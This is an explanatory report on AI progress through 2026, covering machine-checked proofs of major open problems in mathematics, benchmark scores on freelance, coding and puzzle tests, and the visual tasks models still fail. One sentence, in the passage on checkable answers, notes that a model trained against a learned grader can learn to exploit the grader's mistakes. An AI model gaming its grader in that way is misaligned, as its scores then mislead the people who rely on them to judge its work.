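Mathematics shows most clearly what reasoning models can do, because a proof is either right or wrong. In sixteen months, AI went from competition problems for teenagers to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question in the field. AI also got much better at ordinary paid work, but in November 2026 the best model still failed more than half of a set of freelance projects.

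### From the olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in English and kept to the contestants' time limit. The year before, DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

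Epoch AI built Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark from research-level problems, each with a final answer that a program can check. The best model scored about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that every earlier model had failed to solve. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

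The people who wrote those problems knew the answers, though, and comparing final answers doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. An open problem has no known solution, and if a computer checks the whole proof, the reasoning is tested too. Most of the major results of 2026 came with such a proof in Lean, a programming language that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the ones before.

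In August 2026, Anthropic described asking its model Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a related new result, which two of the company's mathematicians then examined. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Credit for the solution is hard to divide. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about his dealings with OpenAI and about the progress he and a colleague had made on a programme that two other mathematicians had begun.

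On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settle 372 open problems. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that the model had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given, which implies that OpenAI had tried more than 3,700. Counting only the successes would greatly overstate the model's reliability.

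### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about where a certain function equals zero. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes are below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of x. When x is 10^12, the square root is a million, and the formula is off by about 38,000 from the true count of 37,607,912,018.

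Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to a case that resembled that setting. Claude then took over more and more of the argument until, in his words, it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

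In the 20th century, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method depends on counting some zeros several times, and there is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers. The new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of operations called theta lifts. One of Claude's contributions was to suggest how long the chain should be. The argument was finished on 16 November, about six weeks after an OpenAI result of 6 October that used a related idea.

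So a person chose the problem, used expert judgment about where to look and supplied the opening idea. Alpöge also acknowledged releasing the proof before mastering all the mathematics in it. This is unusual, and was acceptable only because a computer had checked the proof.

The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. Lean doesn't accept an argument for being persuasive, but it will verify the wrong theorem if someone has stated the problem incorrectly. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, explained how they ruled this out. They took the statement of the hypothesis from the library, where experts had already vetted it, and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's files proved exactly that statement. Dozens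 of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, and two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. One independent checker processed the entire export in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on university computers the next day and found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

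Understanding the proof took longer. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove. Three days later a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, and Rubinstein also confirmed that one.

Dziri and colleagues had argued that small errors ruin long chains of reasoning. The original proof has 17 million lines, so a model that got 99.9 percent of them right would make about 17,000 mistakes. Lean flags a faulty line immediately and the model can try again, so mistakes take time to fix but don't accumulate. The proof is also evidence against the view that networks cannot combine familiar parts in new ways. Its parts, such as Stepanov's method, were in the literature, but nobody had written this argument down before, so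 Claude can't have memorized it.

It is much weaker evidence that larger networks alone would have been enough, because Claude had also been trained with reinforcement learning, wrote out enormous amounts of intermediate work, had a perfect checker and worked with a specialist.

Given the success rate in October, it is still reasonable to suspect that AI companies publicize whichever famous problems happen to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, answers that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. As recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before it arrived they expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well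 after 2026.

### Two results about the limits of computation

Claude had less human help with 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. With n variables, there are 2^n choices to try. Better algorithms had lowered the base of the exponent below 2, but their running time still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 is the conjecture that this growth is unavoidable and that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

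On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the running time is roughly

2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any positive constant c. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that is still low enough to refute the hypothesis. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and no longer have that support.

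Anthropic also reported a refutation, in its case of the exponential time hypothesis. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, or about ten million words. Researchers at the company then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result is better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof is, although people still picked the question.

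The algorithm has no practical use, so the achievement is entirely in the reasoning. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions improves on trying every choice only if the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has around 2^266 atoms. Fortnow expects no version will ever beat the methods engineers already use.

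In November the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. The result concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that make it practical to compute. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, and theorists came to see the question as an easier problem to solve before P versus NP.

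Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c. OpenAI proved a similar bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)), so it eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. But the exponent rises very slowly, and is only 3c for a table with 134 million rows. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, so the number actually needed could still be almost anywhere between Anthropic's bound and 2^n.

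Two companies with separate models reached both results within weeks or hours of each other. That makes luck an unlikely explanation and suggests that the ability doesn't depend on one company's private method.

### Freelance work, mergeable code and new puzzles

Results outside mathematics are more mixed:

| Test | What decides the score | Earlier best (percent) | Later best (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
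| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A program checks the final answer | 5 (July 2025) | 97.6 (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | People compare the work with a professional's | 2.5 (October 2025) | 41.3 (November 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether a project's maintainer would accept the change | | 49.1 (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A program compares the grid with the solution | under 5 (March 2025) | 84.6 (February 2026) |

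Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than about eleven hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. In the first round, nearly half of the failed projects were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and some had files that would not open.

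The 41.3 percent comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent in the same comparison, so one new model roughly doubled the best score. The announcement also gives Fable 5.2's result on FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition. A change to a program can work and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it, for example because it is hard to read or clashes with the rest of the project.

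ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to Chollet's original ARC puzzles. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, and the average test-taker scored about 60 percent. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45 percent at about 77 dollars a puzzle, and in February 2026 a newer version scored 84.6 percent at about 14 dollars. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, paid its human test-takers about 17 dollars a puzzle.

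In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions. A player must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and loses points for using more moves than people need. People could finish all the games, while the leading models scored below 1 percent at launch. Launch scores go out of date quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under 5 percent to almost 85 percent in eleven months.

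### Do checkable answers explain the difference?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Two of them argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is transformative in the way electricity and the internet were. They now think the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will.

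Checkable answers should help in training, because reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts, and a program can score millions of attempts at a proof or a piece of code. They should also help after training. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, 500 attempts will almost certainly include a success, and a checker can find it. Without a checker, a client who receives 500 architectural drawings, of which one or two in every hundred are good, has to look through them all. A checker can also catch mistakes in the middle of the work, as the Riemann proof showed.

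The strongest evidence is that a single model can be excellent at one kind of task and poor at the other. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which few professional mathematicians could do, and failed about four in five freelance projects. The same split appears within programming. Models do very well when code only has to pass its tests, and considerably worse when a maintainer judges it.

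Progress on the open-ended work has also been fast, however. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Percentages are awkward to compare when one test is nearly solved, so this comparison uses odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds of success on the index rose about 27-fold, from 1 to 39 to 7 to 10, while those on Tier 4 rose about 770-fold over fourteen months. By this measure, mathematics did pull ahead of open-ended work. But now that Tier 4 is saturated, the gap between these two tests can only narrow, and whether mathematics is still pulling ahead will depend on which new tests people compare.

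"Checkable" is also a matter of degree. At the 2025 olympiad, the models wrote proofs in English that only people could grade. Later that year, DeepSeek trained one model to grade written proofs and another to write proofs that the first would score highly, and it also reached the gold-medal standard. DeepSeek had avoided such graders when it trained R1, because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. If developers can build reliable graders for essays, designs or business plans, more kinds of work will become checkable.

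A checkable answer is also not enough for a model to succeed. All of the problems that OpenAI gave its model before October's release had solutions that could in principle be checked, and the model failed on more than 90 percent of them. A program also scores every move in ARC-AGI-3 and every submission in WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Both tests are unlike the tasks developers train on. In its review of 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that reliable automation requires both a way to verify the result and a base model that already knows enough about the subject. These two conditions fit the evidence better than checkability alone.

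The freelance projects also differ from mathematics in that many require an agent to look at a drawing, a video or a 3D model and notice what is wrong with it. The agent might fail because nobody could score that kind of work in training, or because it cannot see well enough. The index doesn't distinguish between these causes.

So checkability explains much of the speed of progress, but it concerns how developers train and use networks, not which kinds of thinking networks can do. Proving a theorem takes as many dependent steps as almost any human activity, and people expected it to be among the last things networks would learn.

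### An argument from syllogisms

*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, June 2026) argues that no amount of training data will enable a neural network to reason at the symbolic level, and that this limits its logical reasoning in general. The paper examines the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Of the 256 forms of syllogism, 24 are valid. The paper defines reasoning at the symbolic level as recognizing every valid form and being able to construct a counterexample to every invalid one, even with unfamiliar material.

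To test language models, they gave all 256 forms to GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano in four versions, which used ordinary words, doubled words such as "City_Socrates", single letters and long random strings. The table gives each result as a number of forms out of 256.

| Version | GPT-5-nano, right decision | GPT-5-nano, right decision and explanation | GPT-5, right decision | GPT-5, right decision and explanation |
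|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 250 | 160 | 255 | 239 |
| Doubled words | 252 | 230 | 255 | 234 |
| Single letters | 250 | 226 | 251 | 236 |
| Random strings | 247 | 222 | 256 | 231 |

GPT-5's decisions were almost all correct, but 6 to 10 percent of them came with a faulty explanation. Minerva had a similar weakness, reaching some correct answers through faulty reasoning. This matters to anyone who relies on the explanations.

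Dong and colleagues did not train either model or vary its data, so their result isn't evidence of a limit to scaling. The only evidence about size is the comparison between the two models, in which the larger one gave more correct explanations in all four versions.

The experiment with growing amounts of data used Euler Net, a small image network that takes each premise as a picture of two circles. "All A are B", for example, is a circle inside another. The network had scored 99.8 percent on pictures like those in its training set, but it scored 56 percent on randomly placed circles. Dong and colleagues then trained it repeatedly on new examples of the errors it made, and after 19 rounds it reached 97.8 percent. They stress the remaining 2.2 points, but 19 rounds don't establish where the score would stop rising. When they tested the final network on syllogisms built from a dictionary, it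 answered 76 percent correctly overall and made no errors on 8 of the 24 valid forms.

Their case therefore rests on theoretical arguments, which have gaps. One argument uses the fact that "all A are C" and "some A are C" both follow from "all A are B" and "all B are C". A language model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 100 percent, so it can't give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100 percent. But this only means that the model must choose which of two valid conclusions to write. If someone asks about each conclusion separately, the model can answer "valid" both times with near certainty. In one version of the test, GPT-5 judged all 256 forms correctly.

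They also argue that training stops once accuracy reaches 100 percent, so a network that gets the right answers can't go on to learn the right reasons. But training usually lowers a loss that keeps falling after every answer is correct, and developers can also score the explanations.

Dong and colleagues' last argument is that there will always be more strange inputs. Euler Net sometimes completed two half-circles into whole circles and reasoned about those. They could teach it to reject such pictures, but then three-quarter circles would cause trouble, and so on without end. This shows that a perfect test score doesn't guarantee correct reasoning on every input. The same is true of perception networks, which passed human scores anyway, and of people, who often make mistakes with syllogisms. In mathematics, a proof checker guarantees correctness, so the network only has to find a proof that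 passes.

Dong and colleagues accept that a neural network can represent the rules. They have built one that handles syllogisms perfectly without any training data, by arranging spheres in space. They disagree with proponents of scaling about what a network can learn from examples.

### What sceptics and forecasters now expect

Gary Marcus has held a related position since 1998. In his older post *Breaking news*, he concludes from it that some cases will always fall outside the training data, so language models will never be reliable. The post also calls driverless cars mere demonstrations, which stopped being true when Waymo began selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week. In July 2025, after models had improved by running code, Marcus argued that this vindicated his long-standing advice to combine networks with symbolic programs. His argument also has some force for the Riemann proof,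 since Lean is a symbolic program, but Lean only checked the steps, and the network had to produce them. Marcus's claim about reliability has held up better than his claim about reasoning.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company, thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because text contains too little about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He wants networks that learn to predict what will happen in the world, in terms of abstract features instead of words or pixels. A language model that became good at physical tasks would contradict his view directly, but proofs don't, because mathematics needs little knowledge of the physical world.

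Chollet partly changed his mind in December 2024, when he accepted that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to new puzzles in a way earlier models could not. He still denies that larger pretraining runs achieved this. In a 2025 talk he noted that a roughly 50,000-fold increase in pretraining had raised scores on the first ARC test only from 0 to about 10 percent, and that the rest of the gain came from models that search and adapt while they work on a problem. The big jump did come with reasoning models, but reinforcement learning also works better when it starts from a better pretrained network.

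Fortnow is one of the few people who still name a specific task they expect AI to fail at. According to Computational Complexity, he believes P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, though he has given up predicting what it will prove next. Bettors disagree. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50 percent after the Riemann proof, up from 5 percent a week earlier. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction.

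On 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind. He had argued in 2025 that models were held back because they couldn't learn on the job as a new employee does, and earlier in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil had argued in 2025 that automating the economy would take many abilities that models lacked, and that AI research itself would run short of computing power for experiments.

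Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research is more like mathematics or freelance work. Some AI research can be scored quickly and objectively, for example by checking whether a change to the training method lowers the loss. But there is no such score for choosing which experiments deserve a month of scarce computing time, and an AI that proposes 500 ideas for a large training run can't test them all.

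## 2024 to 2026: visual tests that leading models still fail

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but it got almost half the questions wrong on a visual test where people score 93 percent. A decade earlier, networks were overtaking people at recognizing photographs, and reasoning seemed out of reach. This is a reversal only if today's models fail at the same kind of perception that networks had mastered by 2017.

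### Image and speech recognition in 2026

Naming the main object in a photograph stopped being a useful test of the best networks some years ago. In 2022, Google's CoCa matched the official label with its first guess on 91 percent of ImageNet's test photographs. That same year, Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every answer from a few top networks that had been marked wrong. Nearly half were correct, because the network had named something that was in the picture, but about 40 percent looked obviously wrong to the reviewers.

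Networks also do well on categories that most people never learn. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a system that can identify hundreds of car makes and models but might still miss that cars and airplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal.

Speech recognition has kept improving too. Canary-Qwen, a 2.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia released in July 2025, gets 1.6 percent of the words wrong on clearly read audiobooks. Online workers whom Baidu hired in 2015 to transcribe the same recordings got 5.8 percent wrong. On recordings of meetings, where people interrupt one another, the model gets about 10 percent wrong.

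Networks are still at or above human level on the tasks from the old competitions. The visual tests they fail either remove the cues that networks normally rely on or require more than naming what is in the image.

### Silhouettes and touching circles

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in the journal *iScience* that compared people with more than 200 networks of widely different designs. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were plain black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the whole picture with many small objects, keeping their internal details but destroying the usual outline.

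The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object, and none matched the human pattern across all the conditions. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that the networks labelled "crossword puzzle", an ImageNet category.

The cause is less clear than the result. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports the study's conclusion that the failure comes from the way networks see, not from a lack of data or scale. But it also gives the study's leading hypothesis, that standard training sets lead networks to rely on texture because texture and label so often go together. That would be a problem with the data. Comparing 200 existing networks can't easily settle the matter, because they differ in design, size and training.

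Other results suggest that scale does help. Google's ViT-22B, a 2023 network with 22 billion parameters, relied on shape in 87 percent of its decisions about pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96 percent for people and 20 to 30 percent for most earlier networks. *The Limits of Scale* summarizes a more controlled experiment by Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, who trained over 600 networks on measured amounts of data. The networks' mistakes became more like people's as compute grew, and extra data helped more than extra parameters. However, the experiment did not test silhouettes separately.

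A network can also prefer shape to texture and still be poor at recognizing shapes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (May 2026) tested five top networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. The networks slightly preferred shape, naming it in 35 percent of trials and the texture in 27 percent. People named the shape correctly in 87 percent of trials. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers told people which of the two to name and gave the networks no such instruction. But even when either answer counted, the networks were right only about 61 percent of the time.

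Vision-language models have trouble with even simpler pictures. Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested four leading models on seven tasks in *Vision language models are blind* (2024), such as deciding whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross and identifying the circled letter in a word. The models were right 58 percent of the time on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 78 percent of the time. The models made almost no mistakes when the shapes were far apart. They could therefore see and count the circles, but they lacked precise information about position.

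Those scores are for models from 2024. In January 2026, Liang Chen and colleagues released BabyVision, a set of 388 questions that test basic visual skills small children have. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the strongest models, scored 49.7 percent, while adults scored 94.1 percent.

### Inferring what a picture does not show

While BabyVision's questions are about things visible in the picture, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out what a picture only implies. The test has 288 images and 234 silent video clips, each with an open-ended question. Reviewers kept 522 of the 3,466 questions that people wrote. They rejected those that required expert knowledge, those on which people might disagree, and those that anyone could answer from a close-up of part of the picture.

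Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives several example questions from a visual test that the AI company built with Scale AI, which sells training data. One picture shows a striped flag on a pole against an open sky, and the question is which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered right to left in each of three attempts. Another picture shows a small aircraft in a hangar with several people around it, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew preparing it. The aircraft's open access panels show that they are crew, but all three models answered visitors every time. These examples come from the questions that all three models consistently failed, so they are not typical of the test.

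GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models, at 53.6 percent, and most of them scored below 40 percent. Twenty people tested under the same conditions scored 93.1 percent. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6 percent, so most of its correct answers depended on them.

Newer models did much better than older ones from the same product line:

| Product line | Oldest version tested (percent) | Newest version tested (percent) |
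|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT Sol | 30.0 (GPT-5.6) | 46.6 (GPT-6.1) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | 23.5 (Opus 4.8) | 44.6 (Opus 5.5) |
| Google's Gemini Flash | 32.6 (Gemini 3.5) | 41.6 (Gemini 3.8) |

Guo and colleagues conclude that this ability has lagged as models have been scaled on current benchmarks. The scores in the table suggest that it is improving quickly from a low level. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gain came from model size, data or later training.

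### Where the wrong answers come from

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. They attributed 53 percent to errors of perception, such as misjudging a size or which way something faces, 41 percent to errors in inferring something hidden, and only 5 percent to faulty logic. The most common single cause, at 21 percent of the failures, was missing a decisive visual cue, such as the open panels on the aircraft. They counted this as an error of inference, but it could equally be classed as an error of perception, which would raise perception's share to 74 percent.

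Letting models examine the pictures more closely helped considerably. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent when it could run code on the images as an agent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3 percent. Across the four combinations of model and agent software that Guo and colleagues tried, the number of missed cues fell from 154 to 110. But enlarging a flat image adds no information about depth, and errors in which a model took two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space fell only from 102 to 101.

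Longer thinking helped less reliably. GPT-6 Astra generally did better at higher effort settings, but on questions about what had happened before a scene, its score fell from 64 to 50 percent between one setting and the next higher one. The 11 kinds of question average fewer than 50 examples each, so the drop is about seven answers and may be due to chance.

*Perception First* (2026) found a clearer effect on ImplicitQA, a set of questions about what videos imply. Every method the paper tested for adding structured reasoning lowered its system's score. Advice on how to judge depth, the system's weakest skill, lowered the score by 5.8 points because it led the model to reason its way out of correct first impressions. The system did worst on questions about depth, viewpoint and counting, and answered nearly all the questions about causes and social situations correctly.

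Guo and colleagues found the opposite for social questions, which were the weakest area for 21 of 25 models. The models averaged 24.4 percent on social questions and 34.1 percent on the rest. The grading may explain part of this, since an answer had to satisfy every point on a list. The finding about depth is firmer because the studies agree on it.

### Reading scientific images

Scientists often need exact readings from images. Handshake AI's VIALS benchmark tests models on questions about scientific images, and Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports current models' scores on its 161 tasks. Models can use code to enlarge and measure the images, and they pass a task only if they answer correctly in all three attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with 64 percent, and GPT-6 Astra got 63 percent.

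One task is to find the weight range of the protein at spot 22 in an image of a gel, a slab in which proteins have separated by weight. The spot is faint, and its printed label is slightly above it. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the right answer, 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times, drew grids and reference lines on it, and answered 50 to 70. It had apparently measured the position of the label instead of the spot.

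The strict scoring understates the models' ability only slightly. GPT-6 Astra failed about a quarter of the tasks in every attempt and had mixed results on only about one in eight. The tasks require scientific training and the published results include no human score, so although VIALS-AA shows that models misread images, it doesn't show that people read them better.

### Error floors in 26 vision-language models

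If larger models would fix these problems, the failures say little about limits. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, looked for a floor that neither larger models nor sharper images would remove. In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, and a language model, called the backbone, reads these together with the question. The study fits this formula to the share of wrong answers:

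error = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the number of parameters in the backbone and R is the number of visual tokens. The second term shrinks as the backbone grows, and the third shrinks as the model receives more of the image. The constant e∞ is the error floor. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same form for pretraining loss, with training tokens in place of visual tokens.

Zhao and colleagues tested 26 models from two open families, Alibaba's QwenVL and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL, with backbones of about 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of high-resolution images. Some questions concern a tiny detail in a crowded scene, and others require comparing several parts of the picture. The researchers resized every image to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on its longer side. This gave 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size,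 and more than half a million answers. The fitted formula was typically off by about 4 percentage points.

They then fitted it separately to perception questions and reasoning questions, for each benchmark and each of the five model series:

| | Perception questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error floor | 0.073 | 0.155 |
| Median error floor | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Fits with a floor of 0.01 or less (percent) | 72 | 53 |
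| Fits with a floor of 0.20 or more (percent) | 20 | 33 |

The mean error floor is twice as high for reasoning as for perception, but both medians are the lowest value the fitting program allowed. So in most fits of either kind, the error would eventually fall to almost nothing. The percentages imply 25 fits for perception and 15 for reasoning, with 5 of each having a high floor. Without those ten, both means would be below 0.05. The gap therefore comes from a few groups of questions, and these results show no general floor for reasoning about images.

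The floors varied by skill and subject. They were mostly near zero for reading text and identifying objects. The highest floor was 0.78, about the error rate of guessing among four or five options, for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite photographs.

Models may take a long time to approach an error floor of almost zero. For the typical InternVL fit, α is 0.19, so halving the part of the error that depends on backbone size takes about 38 times as many parameters. For the typical QwenVL fit, α is 0.59, so it takes about three times as many.

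Zhao and colleagues also tracked individual questions. They paired each question with each model series, which gave 19,890 trajectories, and averaged each trajectory's accuracy over all backbone and image sizes. In 30.7 percent of the trajectories, the average was below 20 percent. For these, the probability the models assigned to the correct option rose by only 0.014 between the quarter of the tests with the least compute and the quarter with the most. For questions of medium difficulty, it rose by 0.239. Reasoning questions fell into the lowest group 42.2 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for perception questions.

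Zhao and colleagues describe these questions as wrong at every scale they tested, but the criterion was an average below 20 percent, which is looser. In a series with four backbone sizes and six image sizes, the largest model could answer a question correctly at four image sizes and the average would still be only 17 percent. A question can also fall below 20 percent by chance. A fifth of the questions appeared at just one image size, so each of their trajectories has only four or six answers. A series of models guessing among four options would average below 20 percent about a third of the time with four answers and about half the time with six.

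### Can small open models speak for the largest ones?

The models had to answer with a single letter and could not write out any reasoning. Written steps had roughly tripled PaLM's score on word problems, and the leading models of 2026 depend on them. The study therefore measured what a network can answer almost immediately, and the single-letter rule probably lowered scores most on reasoning questions.

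The formula also counts only the parameters of the backbone. If an encoder fails to pass on where two lines cross, a larger language model can't recover the information, and the resulting errors show up as a floor, even though a better encoder might remove them. The problem is worse for InternVL, which cuts an image into tiles based mostly on its proportions, not its size. Going from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70 percent of the questions. With so little variation in R, the fit can hardly distinguish errors caused by missing detail from errors that nothing would remove.

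The remaining difference is size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, but results on Humanity's Sixth Sense suggest that their more expensive models are better at visual tasks. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model to run in VIALS-AA, scored 21.0 percent on Humanity's Sixth Sense, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent. Anthropic's models fit this pattern less well, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1. The study of 26 models is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit, though it is good evidence about how to choose a small model for a given budget.

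### Why seeing lags behind proving

One explanation is that developers have trained these models mainly for text, with reinforcement learning mostly on mathematics and code. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found direct support for this. They trained simple classifiers on the output of the image encoders, and the classifiers could solve the tasks with circles and lines. The encoders had therefore captured the necessary information, but the language models had failed to turn it into correct answers.

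Shared training habits would also explain why models from different companies fail in the same way. On questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense that at least five models got wrong, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause, whereas random errors would have had more varied causes.

A more mechanical explanation is that the models lose detail. InternVL turns each square of 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 colour values, into one visual token. Many systems also shrink large images or skip most frames of a video. More visual input helps. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher on the clips in Humanity's Sixth Sense with 500 frames per video than with 10, and agents that could zoom in missed fewer cues. But loss of detail does not explain the errors about depth, which zooming did not reduce, or the mistakes with large, simple shapes.

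The models may also have been trained on too little of the right kind of data about physical scenes. The internet has plenty of photographs and video, but most of it has no record of how far away things are or how the camera moved. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, presented in May 2026) evaluated networks trained on sequences of views of the same scene, together with information about the observer's movement. These were the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on 3D perception.

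Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes a similar result for outlines. Networks became better at following contours of many curvatures after further training on the kinds that people find easiest. Training on other curvatures did not help them handle as wide a range. In both cases better training data brought networks closer to people. Inadequate training data is the best-supported explanation for the trouble with shape and depth. However, the networks that solved these tasks were specialized, and nobody has shown that the same data would give a general model the other abilities that Humanity's Sixth Sense requires.

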